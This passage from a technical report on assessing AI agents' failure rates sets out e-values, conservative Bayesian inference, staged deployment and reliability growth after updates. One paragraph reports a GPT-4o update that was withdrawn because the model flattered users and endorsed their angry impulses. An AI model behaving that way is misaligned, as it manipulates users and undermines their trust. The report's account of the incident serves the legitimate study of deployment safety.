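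Some sites may report an ordinary p-value instead. Vovk and Wang convert a p-value p into an e-value with a function called a calibrator, such as 1/(2√p), but the conversion loses much of the evidence. A site that completes a planned 461,000 tasks without a failure has a p-value of 0.01 against the limit, which the calibrator converts to an e-value of 5. Betting on a failure rate of a tenth of the limit gives an e-value of 63 from the same record. Sites should therefore share their counts of tasks and failures.

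### Any site, every site or the average site

The product of 30 rejects the hypothesis that all three sites are at or above the limit. The developer can conclude that at least one site is below it, but not that all three are.

To claim that every site is below the limit, the developer has to reject the hypothesis that at least one is not. The developer can test this hypothesis with the smallest e-value, because it can't exceed the e-value of whichever site is unsafe. Here it is only 0.5. Each site must reach 20 on its own, but this threshold doesn't rise with the number of sites. Safe sites can still fall short by chance. If each of ten independent safe sites has an 80% chance of reaching 20 by a deadline, all ten do so only 11% of the time.

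Testing a claim about the fleet's average rate requires the pooled record, in which each site counts in proportion to its tasks. The e-values alone are not enough, because two different sets of records can both give e-values of 30, 2 and 0.5.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site bets on 0.3 of the limit | 486,000 tasks, no failures | 443,000 tasks, 2 failures | 417,000 tasks, 3 failures | 1,346,000 tasks, 5 failures |
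| A and B bet on 0.1, C bets on 0.9 | 378,000 tasks, no failures | 77,000 tasks, no failures | 1,000,000 tasks, 16 failures | 1,455,000 tasks, 16 failures |

When every site uses the same fixed bet, the product equals the e-value of the pooled record. The bound on the running average then applies to the whole fleet, so a product of 30 supports the claim that the fleet's average rate was below the limit. In the example with different bets, the fleet's observed rate is 1.1 in 100,000, above the limit. The product is still 30 because site C's cautious bet lowered it only a little, despite the site's 16 failures. A single bet on 0.3 times the limit gives the pooled record an e-value of only 0.0001.

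A fleet average below the limit can also hide a site that exceeds it. For example, if one site handles 5% of the tasks and fails at ten times the limit, and all the other sites fail at half the limit, the fleet average is still just below the limit.

The average also changes when work moves between sites, even if each site's own rate stays the same. Suppose the bet at every site is on 0.3 of the limit, as in the table's first row, and the developer plans to send 60% of future tasks to site C and 20% to each of the others. The developer can calculate an upper bound for each site, allowing a third of the 5% error for each, and then weight the bounds by the new shares. The sites' bounds are 1.2, 2.1 and 2.6 in 100,000, so the bound for the new mix is 2.2 in 100,000, compared with a pooled bound of 0.96 in 100,000 for the old mix. Turner and Grünwald have developed e-value methods for counts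 stratified in this way.

For alarms, the developer usually wants to know whether any site is unsafe, and can test this with a combined e-value. The hypothesis for each site is now that its failure rate is at or below the limit, and a combined e-value of 20 shows that at least one site is above it. If the alarm e-values are 90, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is about 30 but the product is only 0.9, because the two good sites cancel most of the evidence from the bad one. If all three are 3, perhaps because a shared fault has raised every site's failure rate a little, the product is 27 and the average is 3. The average seems the better default, since it also remains valid when the sites are dependent. The developer could conclude that every site is unsafe only if each alarm e-value reached 20.

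### Evidence from earlier versions

Suppose three successive versions of the agent have e-values of 200, 3 and 0.4 against the hypothesis that they are at or above the limit. Their product, 240, shows that at least one version was below the limit. Most of the evidence comes from the oldest version, which may no longer be in use.

To use the product of the three e-values as evidence about the newest version, the developer must also assume that if the newest version's failure rate is at or above the limit, every earlier version's was too. This is true if, for example, no update has raised the failure rate. Under this assumption, all three e-values test the newest version, and multiplying them is valid. A weaker assumption, such as a cap on how much an update can raise the rate, lets the developer reuse only part of the old evidence.

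Operating records can cast doubt on the premise but cannot prove it. Van Meer and Koning test whether outcomes after a change are exchangeable with those before it, and a rejection would indicate that something has changed. But a test may fail to reject because there are too few data. For example, a new version that fails at twice the limit has a 14% chance of completing its first 100,000 tasks without a failure.

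### Simulations, expert reviews and field logs

A simulation measures how often the agent fails in the simulator. To multiply an e-value from the simulation by an e-value from the field, the developer has to assume that an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit in the field would also be at or above the limit in the simulator.

No merging rule can correct for an unrealistic simulator, and the resulting error can be serious because simulated tasks are so easy to run in large numbers. With a bet that the failure rate is a tenth of the limit, 10 million simulated tasks without a failure give an e-value of about 10³⁹. Suppose the agent then fails 30 times in its first 100,000 real tasks, which is 30 times the permitted rate. The product of the two e-values is still about 3 billion, and their average is even larger.

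Field logs come from real use but may omit failures, which would make their e-values too high. An expert review has no sampling process from which to calculate an expected value, so a reviewer's 95% confidence is not an e-value of 20.

Developers can use simulations and reviews more safely by letting them guide the choice of bet before the field data arrive. If the reviewers expect a failure rate of a tenth of the limit, the developer can bet on that rate. A wrong guess may delay the result, but it does not weaken the 5% guarantee.

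### When the decision to stop uses extra information

An e-process is defined relative to a filtration, which is the information available as time passes. It is valid at any stopping time, but only if the stopping rule uses no information outside that filtration. Two monitors can watch the same agent with different filtrations, for instance if one has full logs and the other has only successes and failures.

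Suppose 1 task in 100,000 is a database migration, and the agent fails at every migration and at nothing else, so its failure rate is exactly at the limit. A monitor that records only successes and failures bets that the rate is a tenth of the limit. An operator who can also see the schedule stops the test just before the first migration. The agent has not failed yet, so the monitor's capital has only grown, and the expected value of that capital when the test stops is 10 instead of 1.

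The chance that the capital has reached 20 is still 3.6%, so this one test keeps its 5% guarantee. But the result is no longer an e-value, so the proofs for merging e-values do not apply to it. If two independent sites both stop this way, the average of their results has an expected value of 10, and the product reaches 20 with a probability of 15.5%.

Choe and Ramdas found the same effect with a conformal test martingale, which uses only ranks calculated from the data. They generated independent zeros and ones, so the hypothesis under test was true, and stopped each run at the first five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the martingale's average value when stopped was 1.39. An e-process that used the full data averaged 0.25.

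Their remedy relies on Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that an e-process ever reaches a high value, whoever decides when to stop. The developer takes the highest value e that the less informed monitor has reached and applies a function called an adjuster, such as √e − 1. The adjusted value is valid even given the fuller information, so the developer can average it with the better informed monitor's e-value. For example, if the less informed monitor's highest value is 900 and the other's current value is 12, the adjusted value is 29 and the average is 20.5.

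Adjusting weakens the evidence considerably, and Choe and Ramdas prove that this loss is in a certain sense unavoidable. For a single decision, it is simpler to allow each monitor half of the 5% error probability and act when either reaches 40. In this example, the monitor that peaked at 900 would have justified acting long before its peak. Adjusting seems worth the loss mainly when the developer wants to combine the resulting e-value with further evidence later.

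### Reporting only the best results

If the developer announces that site A is safe because it has the highest e-value, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. With three independent sites exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one site's e-value reaches 20 can be as high as 14%. With ten, it can be about 40%, the figure Valentin gives for ten independent checks at the 5% level. Patra and Jha make the same point about a school district that measures 20 outcomes of a reading app and reports only the most impressive one.

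Vovk and Wang correct for this by replacing each site's e-value with the smallest average over any group of sites that includes it. This lowers site A's e-value from 30 to 10.8. If the e-values are sequential, the developer can instead multiply the 30 by every e-value below 1, which gives 15. Both results are below 20. If the developer had named site A before seeing any results, its e-value of 30 would have needed no correction.

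The correction works because the average of the unsafe sites' e-values is itself an e-value, and no unsafe site's corrected value can exceed it. The chance of declaring even one unsafe site safe, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore at most 5%. The simplest way to control this rate is the Bonferroni correction, which splits the permitted error equally among the sites, as the operator did earlier among monthly tests. For 100 sites, each e-value must then reach 2,000, which takes 845,000 clean tasks per site with a bet on a tenth of the limit.

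A less strict standard limits the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of unsafe sites among those declared safe. A procedure by Wang and Ramdas keeps this rate below 5% under any dependence between the sites. With 100 sites, the developer finds the largest r such that r sites have e-values of at least 2,000/r, and declares those r sites safe. For example, if 40 sites have e-values of at least 50, all 40 are declared safe. Each site needs only 435,000 clean tasks to reach 50.

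This works because any unsafe site on a list of r sites must have an e-value of at least 2,000/r, so its share of the list, 1/r, is at most its e-value divided by 2,000. There are at most 100 unsafe sites, and each one's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of the list that is unsafe is at most 100/2,000, or 5%.

A list of 40 sites can meet this standard on average and still include two unsafe ones. The standard may be acceptable for deciding which alarms to investigate, where a false discovery wastes some time, but it seems too lenient for telling customers that their own sites are safe.

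The same distinction applies to multiple claims about one site. If a safety case depends on ten claims all being true, each claim needs an e-value of 20, with no correction for the number of claims. A correction is needed if the developer tests ten claims and publishes only the ones that pass.

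## Adding prior knowledge: conservative Bayesian inference and staged deployment

Work done before release affects the test only by guiding the choice of bet. For a given bet, the example agent needs the same number of clean tasks to reach an e-value of 20 whether its developer verified it for three years or not at all. Assessors would like to count that work, especially when the limit is so low that supporting it from operation alone would take decades.

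Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine prior knowledge with field data. The assessor expresses their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the operating record to get a posterior. The posterior gives the probability that this particular agent meets its limit, which neither an e-value nor a confidence bound provides.

### Why a full prior is hard to defend

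A prior has to assign a probability to every range of failure rates, and reviews and tests rarely justify that much detail. Suppose two assessors are both 90% confident that the agent fails in at most 1 in 1,000,000 tasks, a tenth of its limit. The first spreads the other 10% evenly over all higher failure rates, up to failure on every task. After 1,000 clean tasks, or about 45 minutes, this assessor is 99.99% confident that the agent meets its limit, because an agent with almost any of those higher rates would have failed by then. The second assessor puts the other 10% just above the limit, and the same 1,000 tasks raise their confidence from 90% to 90.1%.

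Neither assessor has evidence for how they distributed that 10%. People often choose a prior because it is mathematically convenient or looks neutral, as the even spread does. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may do no harm when there are plenty of data, but with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

In conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, the assessor states only a few beliefs and takes the least favourable posterior from all the priors consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues use two beliefs. The first is confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p₀. The second is certainty that the rate is no lower than some tiny value, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

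They prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two failure rates. If the record is clean, the first is ε itself, because a system at ε is less likely to produce a clean record than any other system that meets the goal. The second is just above p₀, because a system there is more likely to produce a clean record than any other system that breaks the claim. After n clean tasks, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

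θ·(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ·(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)·(1 − p₀)ⁿ)

The calculation is easier with odds, which are the confidence divided by the remaining doubt:

odds = θ/(1 − θ) · e^((p₀ − ε)·n)

An assessor who is 90% confident that the agent fails at no more than a tenth of its limit starts with odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the second factor must reach 2.1. This takes 83,000 clean tasks, or two and a half days, compared with 300,000 tasks under the rule of three. An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs 327,000 clean tasks, and one with 10% needs 571,000.

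Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to driverless cars. To be 95% confident that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, an assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million required by the rule of three. The lower figure assumes 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The method requires fewer miles than the rule of three only if the prior confidence is above about 49%.

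The saving therefore depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. They also hope for simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. But Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems were expensive and carefully verified. 90% confidence in a rate a tenth of the limit seems hard to defend for a new kind of AI agent with few comparable predecessors.

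The method requires much more evidence when there are failures. Suppose the agent has one serious failure, and the assessor's floor is 1 failure in a billion tasks. The worst prior then puts the 90% at the floor instead of at the engineering goal. A failure is almost impossible at the floor, so the failure counts strongly against the agent being good. The assessor needs about 996,000 tasks with that one failure to reach 95% confidence, twelve times as many as with no failures. If the floor is 1 in a trillion, they need 1.7 million. If the assessor cannot rule out a failure rate of zero, one failure reduces their guaranteed confidence to zero permanently. In Zhao and colleagues' car example, 43 deaths raise the miles needed to show a 20% improvement on human drivers to 79 billion, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior.

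The method also never supports a limit below the engineering goal. With these beliefs, ten clean months cannot show that the agent fails less often than once in 1,000,000 tasks, although the confidence sequence with a bet of 0.1 would give a limit of 1 in 3 million. To get a lower limit, the assessor must justify another belief, such as 20% confidence in an even lower rate.

The worst prior depends on the quantity being estimated, so an assessor who wants the expected failure rate, or the chance of a month without failures, has to find the worst prior for that quantity. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior that was conservative for a different quantity always errs towards optimism.

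### Staged deployment

Developers often release a system to a few users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly they can expand while keeping the chance of any mishap below a chosen level. In the simplest version, the assessor has prior confidence P that the system has no safety-relevant design fault, so that its failure rate is zero. After t demands without a mishap, the probability of T more is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates q, of

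(P + (1 − P)·(1 − q)^(t + T)) / (P + (1 − P)·(1 − q)^t)

A system with a high q would probably have failed already, and one with a very low q would probably survive the next period too, so the worst-case q lies in between. The result depends only on P and the ratio of T to t. If P is 92% and the system has run without failure so far, we can be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further period five times as long. Bishop and colleagues call this further period the confidence horizon.

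A growing fleet uses up the horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so a horizon of k times past operation lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past period. For k = 5, a year without a mishap then supports about 1.45 more years, compared with five years for a constant fleet.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future time, as a multiple of past time, with steady fleet growth | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for 99% |
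|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, the limitation Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993.

One of Bishop and colleagues' examples is a vehicle for a restricted site, such as a mine. Five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap, which would support ten more years of operation for a fleet of five. The factory then starts delivering ten vehicles a month, and the horizon drops to ten months before growing again. If the factory delivers only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. Raising production for an established fleet also shortens the horizon. After five years of steady growth the horizon is 7.2 years, but doubling production reduces it to 5.8 years and quadrupling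 production reduces it to 4.5.

A failure rate of zero is unrealistic for cars on public roads, so Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, a rate low enough to treat as zero during early tests. The developer wants a 90% chance of no mishap. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If those 13 car-months pass without a mishap, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

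The public bears the risk while the developer measures it. Before the first car has driven, the developer has only the prior, and 80% prior confidence guarantees only about an 80% chance of no mishap in the first month, less than the 90% the developer wanted. Staged deployment limits how many people a bad system can harm, but it cannot show that the first stage is safe. A human supervisor can reduce the danger, as when a person approves each of the agent's payments, but the record then reflects how the agent and supervisor perform together, so the first unsupervised stage still needs its own justification.

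A single mishap disproves the belief that the system has no faults, and the method can then no longer justify operating it. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a car that should go 100 million without one. Later the method becomes useless, because even a good fleet will eventually have accidents. If the example agent fails at its limit, the method becomes useless for it within days. The method is better suited to rarer events, such as a leak of customer data past a simple filter that an assessor believes has no faults.

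### How a clean record can lower confidence

In the calculations so far, more failure-free operation never reduces confidence, but it can if the assessor models operating conditions separately or doubts that the demands are independent.

Popov (2025) gives an invented example with five kinds of road conditions in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. The developer expects the most dangerous kind to make up 10% of all miles. Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident, and 127 of the 500 miles are in the most dangerous conditions. The developer lowers its estimate of the accident rate in those conditions from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, but raises its estimate of their share of all driving from 10% to 23%. Popov's figures imply that the expected overall accident rate rises from 2.3 to about 2.5 per 1,000 miles. If the developer had kept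 its original estimate of the mix of conditions, the expected overall rate would have fallen to about 2.0.

The rise makes sense if customers chose the trips, because those miles are evidence about future use and the developer was wrong about the mix. If engineers chose difficult routes for the test, the miles provide little evidence about future use, and the developer shouldn't update the mix. In either case, a total of 500 clean miles leaves out information that the assessor needs.

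A clean record can also become grounds for suspicion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that demands are independent. The worst prior then includes a system that fails on either every demand or none. If such a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of always failing, its failure rate is at the limit, but it has a 99.999% chance of a clean record of any length.

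Suppose the assessor is again 90% confident in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000,000, and gives a 1% probability to tasks being positively correlated. In the simplest form of the model, their guaranteed confidence that the agent meets its limit peaks at about 98% after two clean weeks, then falls to 82% after three months and 38% after five. An agent failing once in 1,000,000 tasks would on average have failed five times by then, so the longer the record stays clean, the more likely it is that the agent's tasks all succeed or fail together. In practice, such a record could mean that every task so far was easy, or that the check for failures doesn't work.

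The fall depends on the assessor ruling out failure rates below 1 in 1,000,000. If they instead put the 90% on a failure rate of zero, confidence keeps rising, but only to 98.9%, because no clean record, however long, can distinguish a perfect agent from one whose failures nobody can see. A few failures can help here by showing that the tasks do not all succeed or fail together, though confidence may take a very long time to recover from them. Even small doubts about independence can matter. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests support a 99% bound of about 1 in 21,000 if the tests are independent, but only 1 in 10 if the assessor assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to positive correlation between them.

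### When the record omits the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Some logs record that it failed but not how. If there are no failures, this makes no difference. In their example, an assessor has 95% confidence after about 900 billion correct decisions, and then the monitor fails once. Restoring the 95% takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the analysis uses the type of failure, roughly a thousand times as many as if it ignores the type.

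The gap is that large because the claimed limit in that example is less than 1% above the engineering goal. With the same method, the gap is much smaller for the example agent, whose limit is ten times its goal. Suppose serious failures are either deleted records or wrong payments, and each type has a floor of 1 in 2 billion. After one failure, the agent needs 1.18 million tasks if the analysis accounts for the type of failure, and 996,000 if it does not.

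The difference becomes infinite if the assessor can justify a floor only for the total failure rate. Under the worst prior, a good agent may then never delete records and fail only by paying wrong accounts. One deleted record rules out that good agent, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. An analysis that counts only "one failure" misses this possibility and implies that confidence can recover.

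Salako and Muhammad conclude that conservative Bayesian inference is conservative only for the data and statistical model the assessor gives it. They explain Popov's comparison the same way, saying that the supposedly conservative analysis was too optimistic because it left out the operating conditions. When the failure types are unknown, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. With two failures, for example, the assessor would consider two deletions, two wrong payments, and one of each. Recording the type of each failure from the start takes much less work.

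### Bayesian and anytime-valid guarantees compared

With a clean record, the factor e^((p₀ − ε)·n) in the odds formula equals the operator's e-value for a bet on the engineering goal. The e-value test requires this number to reach 20, while the assessor with 90% prior confidence accepts the claim at 2.1.

This assessor's 95% refers to the agents that pass the test. An individual unsafe agent can have much more than a 5% chance of passing. One exactly at its limit has a 44% chance of completing the 83,000 clean tasks required. Suppose 1,000 agents take the test, 900 good ones with a failure rate a tenth of the limit and 100 bad ones at the limit. About 828 of the good agents and 44 of the bad ones would pass, so 5% of those that pass would be bad. If only 500 were good, that share would be 32%. The e-value's 5% bound on the error rate requires no assumption about how many agents are good.

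Both approaches let the operator check the data at any time. The posterior depends only on the data and the prior, so stopping early does not change it, provided the decision to stop used no other information about the failure rate. The e-value also remains valid when the failure rate changes from task to task, although its conclusion then applies only to the average rate so far. The Bayesian formulas above assume a constant rate. Allowing for changes or dependence requires a more detailed model, with more beliefs to justify.

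The Bayesian approach gives a regulator or insurer a prediction they can use directly, such as "95% confidence of no mishap in the next year". With an e-value, they still have to decide what a past average implies about the future. But the Bayesian prediction also requires the system and its use to stay the same, and it depends on a prior that others may not share.

A developer with a clean record can avoid some of the dispute by publishing the e-value and the prior confidence separately. A customer who gives the agent even odds of meeting its engineering goal can then wait for an e-value of 19, and one who starts at 10% can wait for 171. After a failure, multiplying the prior odds by the e-value no longer gives the conservative answer, so the developer should also publish the number and type of failures.

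## Reliability claims after a fix, an update or a move to new conditions

When the example agent has a serious failure, its developer will usually find the cause and fix it. Strictly speaking, the repaired agent is a new system, so the methods described so far would start a new record or at best average over both versions. Reliability growth models instead predict how far the failure rate falls as the developer finds and removes faults.

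### Predicting the failure rate from a log of repairs

Researchers have published more than a hundred of these models, as Yim (2025) notes in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*. They differ mainly in how much they assume each fix helps. Four of the best known are below. The letter t stands for the number of tasks so far, and the other letters stand for values that the developer estimates from the failure log.

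| Model | Assumption about faults and fixes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | N faults at the start, all equally likely to cause a failure, and each fix is immediate and perfect | φ · (N − i + 1) before failure i |
| Goel-Okumoto | About a faults in total, and people find each remaining one at the same rate b | a · b · e^(−bt) |
| Littlewood-Verrall | Each fix changes the rate by a random amount and may make it worse | α/(β₀ + β₁·i) on average before failure i |
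| Musa-Okumoto | Early fixes remove the most frequent faults, so later fixes help less | λ₀/(1 + λ₀·θ·t) |

Suppose the agent ran 1,000,000 tasks in its first month and had eight serious failures, after 20,000, 60,000, 110,000, 180,000, 260,000, 370,000, 520,000 and 730,000 tasks, and the developer fixed each cause immediately. The ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.4 in 100,000, so these data do not support the limit of 1 in 100,000. But the gaps between failures grew. The failures came at task 281,250 on average, and if the failure rate were constant, the average would be that early only about 2% of the time.

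The developer can fit the Goel-Okumoto model by choosing the a and b that make this log most probable. For k failures in T tasks, with s as the average task number at which they occurred, b is the solution of

s = 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1)

and a = k/(1 − e^(−bT)). Here b is about 3.0 per million tasks and a is about 8.4. The model therefore estimates that 0.4 faults remain and that the agent now fails 1.3 times per million tasks, about an eighth of its limit.

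The Musa-Okumoto model, fitted to the same log, gives a current rate of 3.0 per million. The two models' predictions diverge quickly. Goel-Okumoto predicts 0.4 failures over the next month and still 0.4 over the next year, while Musa-Okumoto predicts 2.1 over the month and 8 over the year. The log is only 1.2 times as probable under Goel-Okumoto as under Musa-Okumoto, which is too small a difference to tell which model is right. The predictions are best estimates with no stated confidence, so neither model's can replace an upper bound in a safety case.

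### Checking the predictions

A developer can test a growth model by comparing each prediction with what happened next. Before each failure, the model gives a probability distribution for when it will occur. After the failure, the developer records u, the probability the model had given to a failure by that time. If the predictions are well calibrated, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a u-plot, which shows the share of values at or below each point, stays close to the diagonal. Too many small values mean that failures are occurring sooner than predicted, so the model is too optimistic.

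A developer can compare two models by their prequential likelihoods. A model's prequential likelihood is the product of the probability densities it assigned in advance to the actual failure times. The better model has the higher likelihood. Suppose the agent's next failure comes after another 200,000 tasks. The chance of a failure by then was 17% under Goel-Okumoto and 42% under Musa-Okumoto. The density at that point is 2.5 times as high under Musa-Okumoto, so this failure favours it by 2.5 to 1.

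Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood applied such checks to real failure logs in 1986 and found that different models often gave very different predictions for the same software. They advised users to choose a model for each system by how well it had predicted that system's failures so far, instead of looking for the best model in general. This is hard to do for a system with eight failures and even harder for one with none.

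To get round the lack of data, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, trained a neural network on artificial failure logs and used it to predict how many more defects would be found in real projects. Across 60 real datasets, it was up to 23.3% more accurate than the traditional models. But the artificial logs were generated by four traditional models that all assume a finite number of defects, so the method seems unlikely to help with software that gains new faults at every update.

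Yim studied software of that kind, using seven years of outage records from machine learning services with billions of users. One-parameter curves fitted poorly, partly because developers who release updates every day or week add faults as well as remove them. Among outages in the last three years, 19% involved experiments, 9% involved migrations and only 3% involved the machine learning itself, though more than half had no labelled cause. General forecasting methods did better. For one type of cause, the best forecast of a year's outages was within 6% of the actual figures. Such forecasts help with staff planning, but a service with regular outages provides far more data than an agent with a few serious failures.

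AI developers also have few public records for testing growth models. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, attribute this partly to companies keeping their data private. They add that operating time is often not a meaningful measure for a text generator, so an error rate per task is better.

### Rare faults and a worst-case bound

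The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models assume that all faults are equally frequent, but fault frequencies varied widely in the IBM software in Adams's 1984 study. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults comes from a small number of frequent ones, which users meet early. He thought that once a product had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer should fix problems as they arose instead of installing every available fix, because fixes can introduce new errors. Few later studies could repeat this analysis because, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*, most fault records don't include how much people used the software. IBM had this data because it charged customers for machine time.

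Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way to bound the failure rate without knowing how frequent each fault is. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ per task, and the developer removes it after its first failure. It survives t tasks with probability e^(−λt), so its average contribution to the failure rate at that point is

λ · e^(−λt)

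If λ is large, the developer has probably found the fault already. If λ is tiny, the fault does little harm. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), with e ≈ 2.718. For N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

N/(e·t)

If the agent had ten faults at release, this gives a failure rate of at most 3.7 per million tasks after 1,000,000 tasks. The bound after a month stays within the agent's limit if there were at most 27 faults at release. The calculation needs only an estimate of N, the number of faults at release, including those the developer has since fixed. It doesn't need a failure log. However, it bounds the average failure rate over all the ways the month could have gone, so a particular agent's rate can be higher than the bound.

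The bound is exact only if every fault has the same, worst possible frequency. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that it is too high by a factor of about four when fault frequencies are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. They later derived a less pessimistic version in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. They also checked the original bound against an experiment with three programs containing 31 faults in total. Most times to the next failure were longer than the bound required. But they already knew the number of faults, while a developer has to estimate it from something like the length of the program.

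The bound rises if developers are slow to diagnose faults. If the agent has to fail twice before its developer can find each cause, the bound for ten faults is 7.4 failures per million tasks instead of 3.7. A faulty repair is less of a problem in the long run, according to Bishop and Bloomfield, because later operation also tends to reveal the new fault. For that fault, though, t starts again from zero. One day after an update, a single new fault can contribute up to 11 failures per million tasks, which alone exceeds the agent's limit. After a week, the figure is 1.6. An agent with weekly updates therefore always stays near the start of the curve, where the bound is loosest.

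### When one update can change every answer

Growth models also assume that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for a small repair to ordinary code, such as a corrected date calculation, because only tasks that use the calculation can change. But retraining a neural network changes weights that it uses for every input. The developer may retrain the agent to stop it paying the wrong account and find that it now deletes records it used to leave alone. N then has no clear meaning, because the old list of faults doesn't describe the new model.

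Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured such changes by giving the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its answers to programming questions that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The later version put formatting marks around its code, which caused part of the second drop. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but the answers still failed for customers whose software ran them directly. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying primes over the same period.

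OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o shows why tests before release may miss such changes. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

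Rare failures are even easier to miss. Suppose retraining removes a fault that made the agent fail 5 times per million tasks, but causes 20 new failures per million on other tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has an 82% chance of showing none of the new failures. The developer would see that the old fault was gone and could easily conclude that the agent was safer.

### How much of the old record to keep

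The simplest policy is to discard the old evidence after a change, as a strict reading of IEC 61508 requires. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too harsh, because small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically. The policy also makes some claims impossible to support. The agent completes only 233,000 tasks between weekly updates, so no version could support a claim that needs 300,000.

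Keeping all the data from the old version can hide a bad update for weeks if that record is long and clean. Discounting the old data by a percentage can be just as misleading. If each old task counts as a tenth of a new one, 3 million clean tasks on the old version count as 300,000 on the new version, which is enough to support the limit before the new version has handled any tasks. Even a 99% discount has this problem if the old record is long enough.

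A better approach is to state how confident we are that the new system is no worse than the old one, and work out how far the old system's record can support a claim about the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this confidence. In one of its examples, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure probability could still be 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it always fails. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected probability is just over 1 in 1,000.

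More tests then hardly help, because the 1 in 1,000 figure limits the result, as the engineering goal did earlier. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old system had no faults, 10,000 tests of the new system without a failure reduce the worst case to about 1 in 27,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using an assessor's distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This shortcut is optimistic, although it looks cautious. In one of their examples, it gives an expected failure probability of 8 in 100,000 after 10,000 clean tests, while the worst case is 14 in 100,000. The gap arises because an improvement can turn a terrible system, which would probably have failed the tests, into a mediocre one that may well pass them.

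### Why more old evidence can make things worse

Salako and colleagues extended this work to evidence from both systems. For the example agent, their formula gives the strange result that more clean tasks on the old version can increase the number the new version needs. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that each version fails in at most 1 in 1,000,000 tasks, is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, and rules out failure rates below 1 in a billion. If the assessor ignores the old version, the new one needs 83,000 clean tasks for 95% confidence that it meets its limit, as calculated earlier. With 220,000 clean tasks on the old version, the new one needs only 48,000, but with 1,000,000 on the old version, it needs 123,000.

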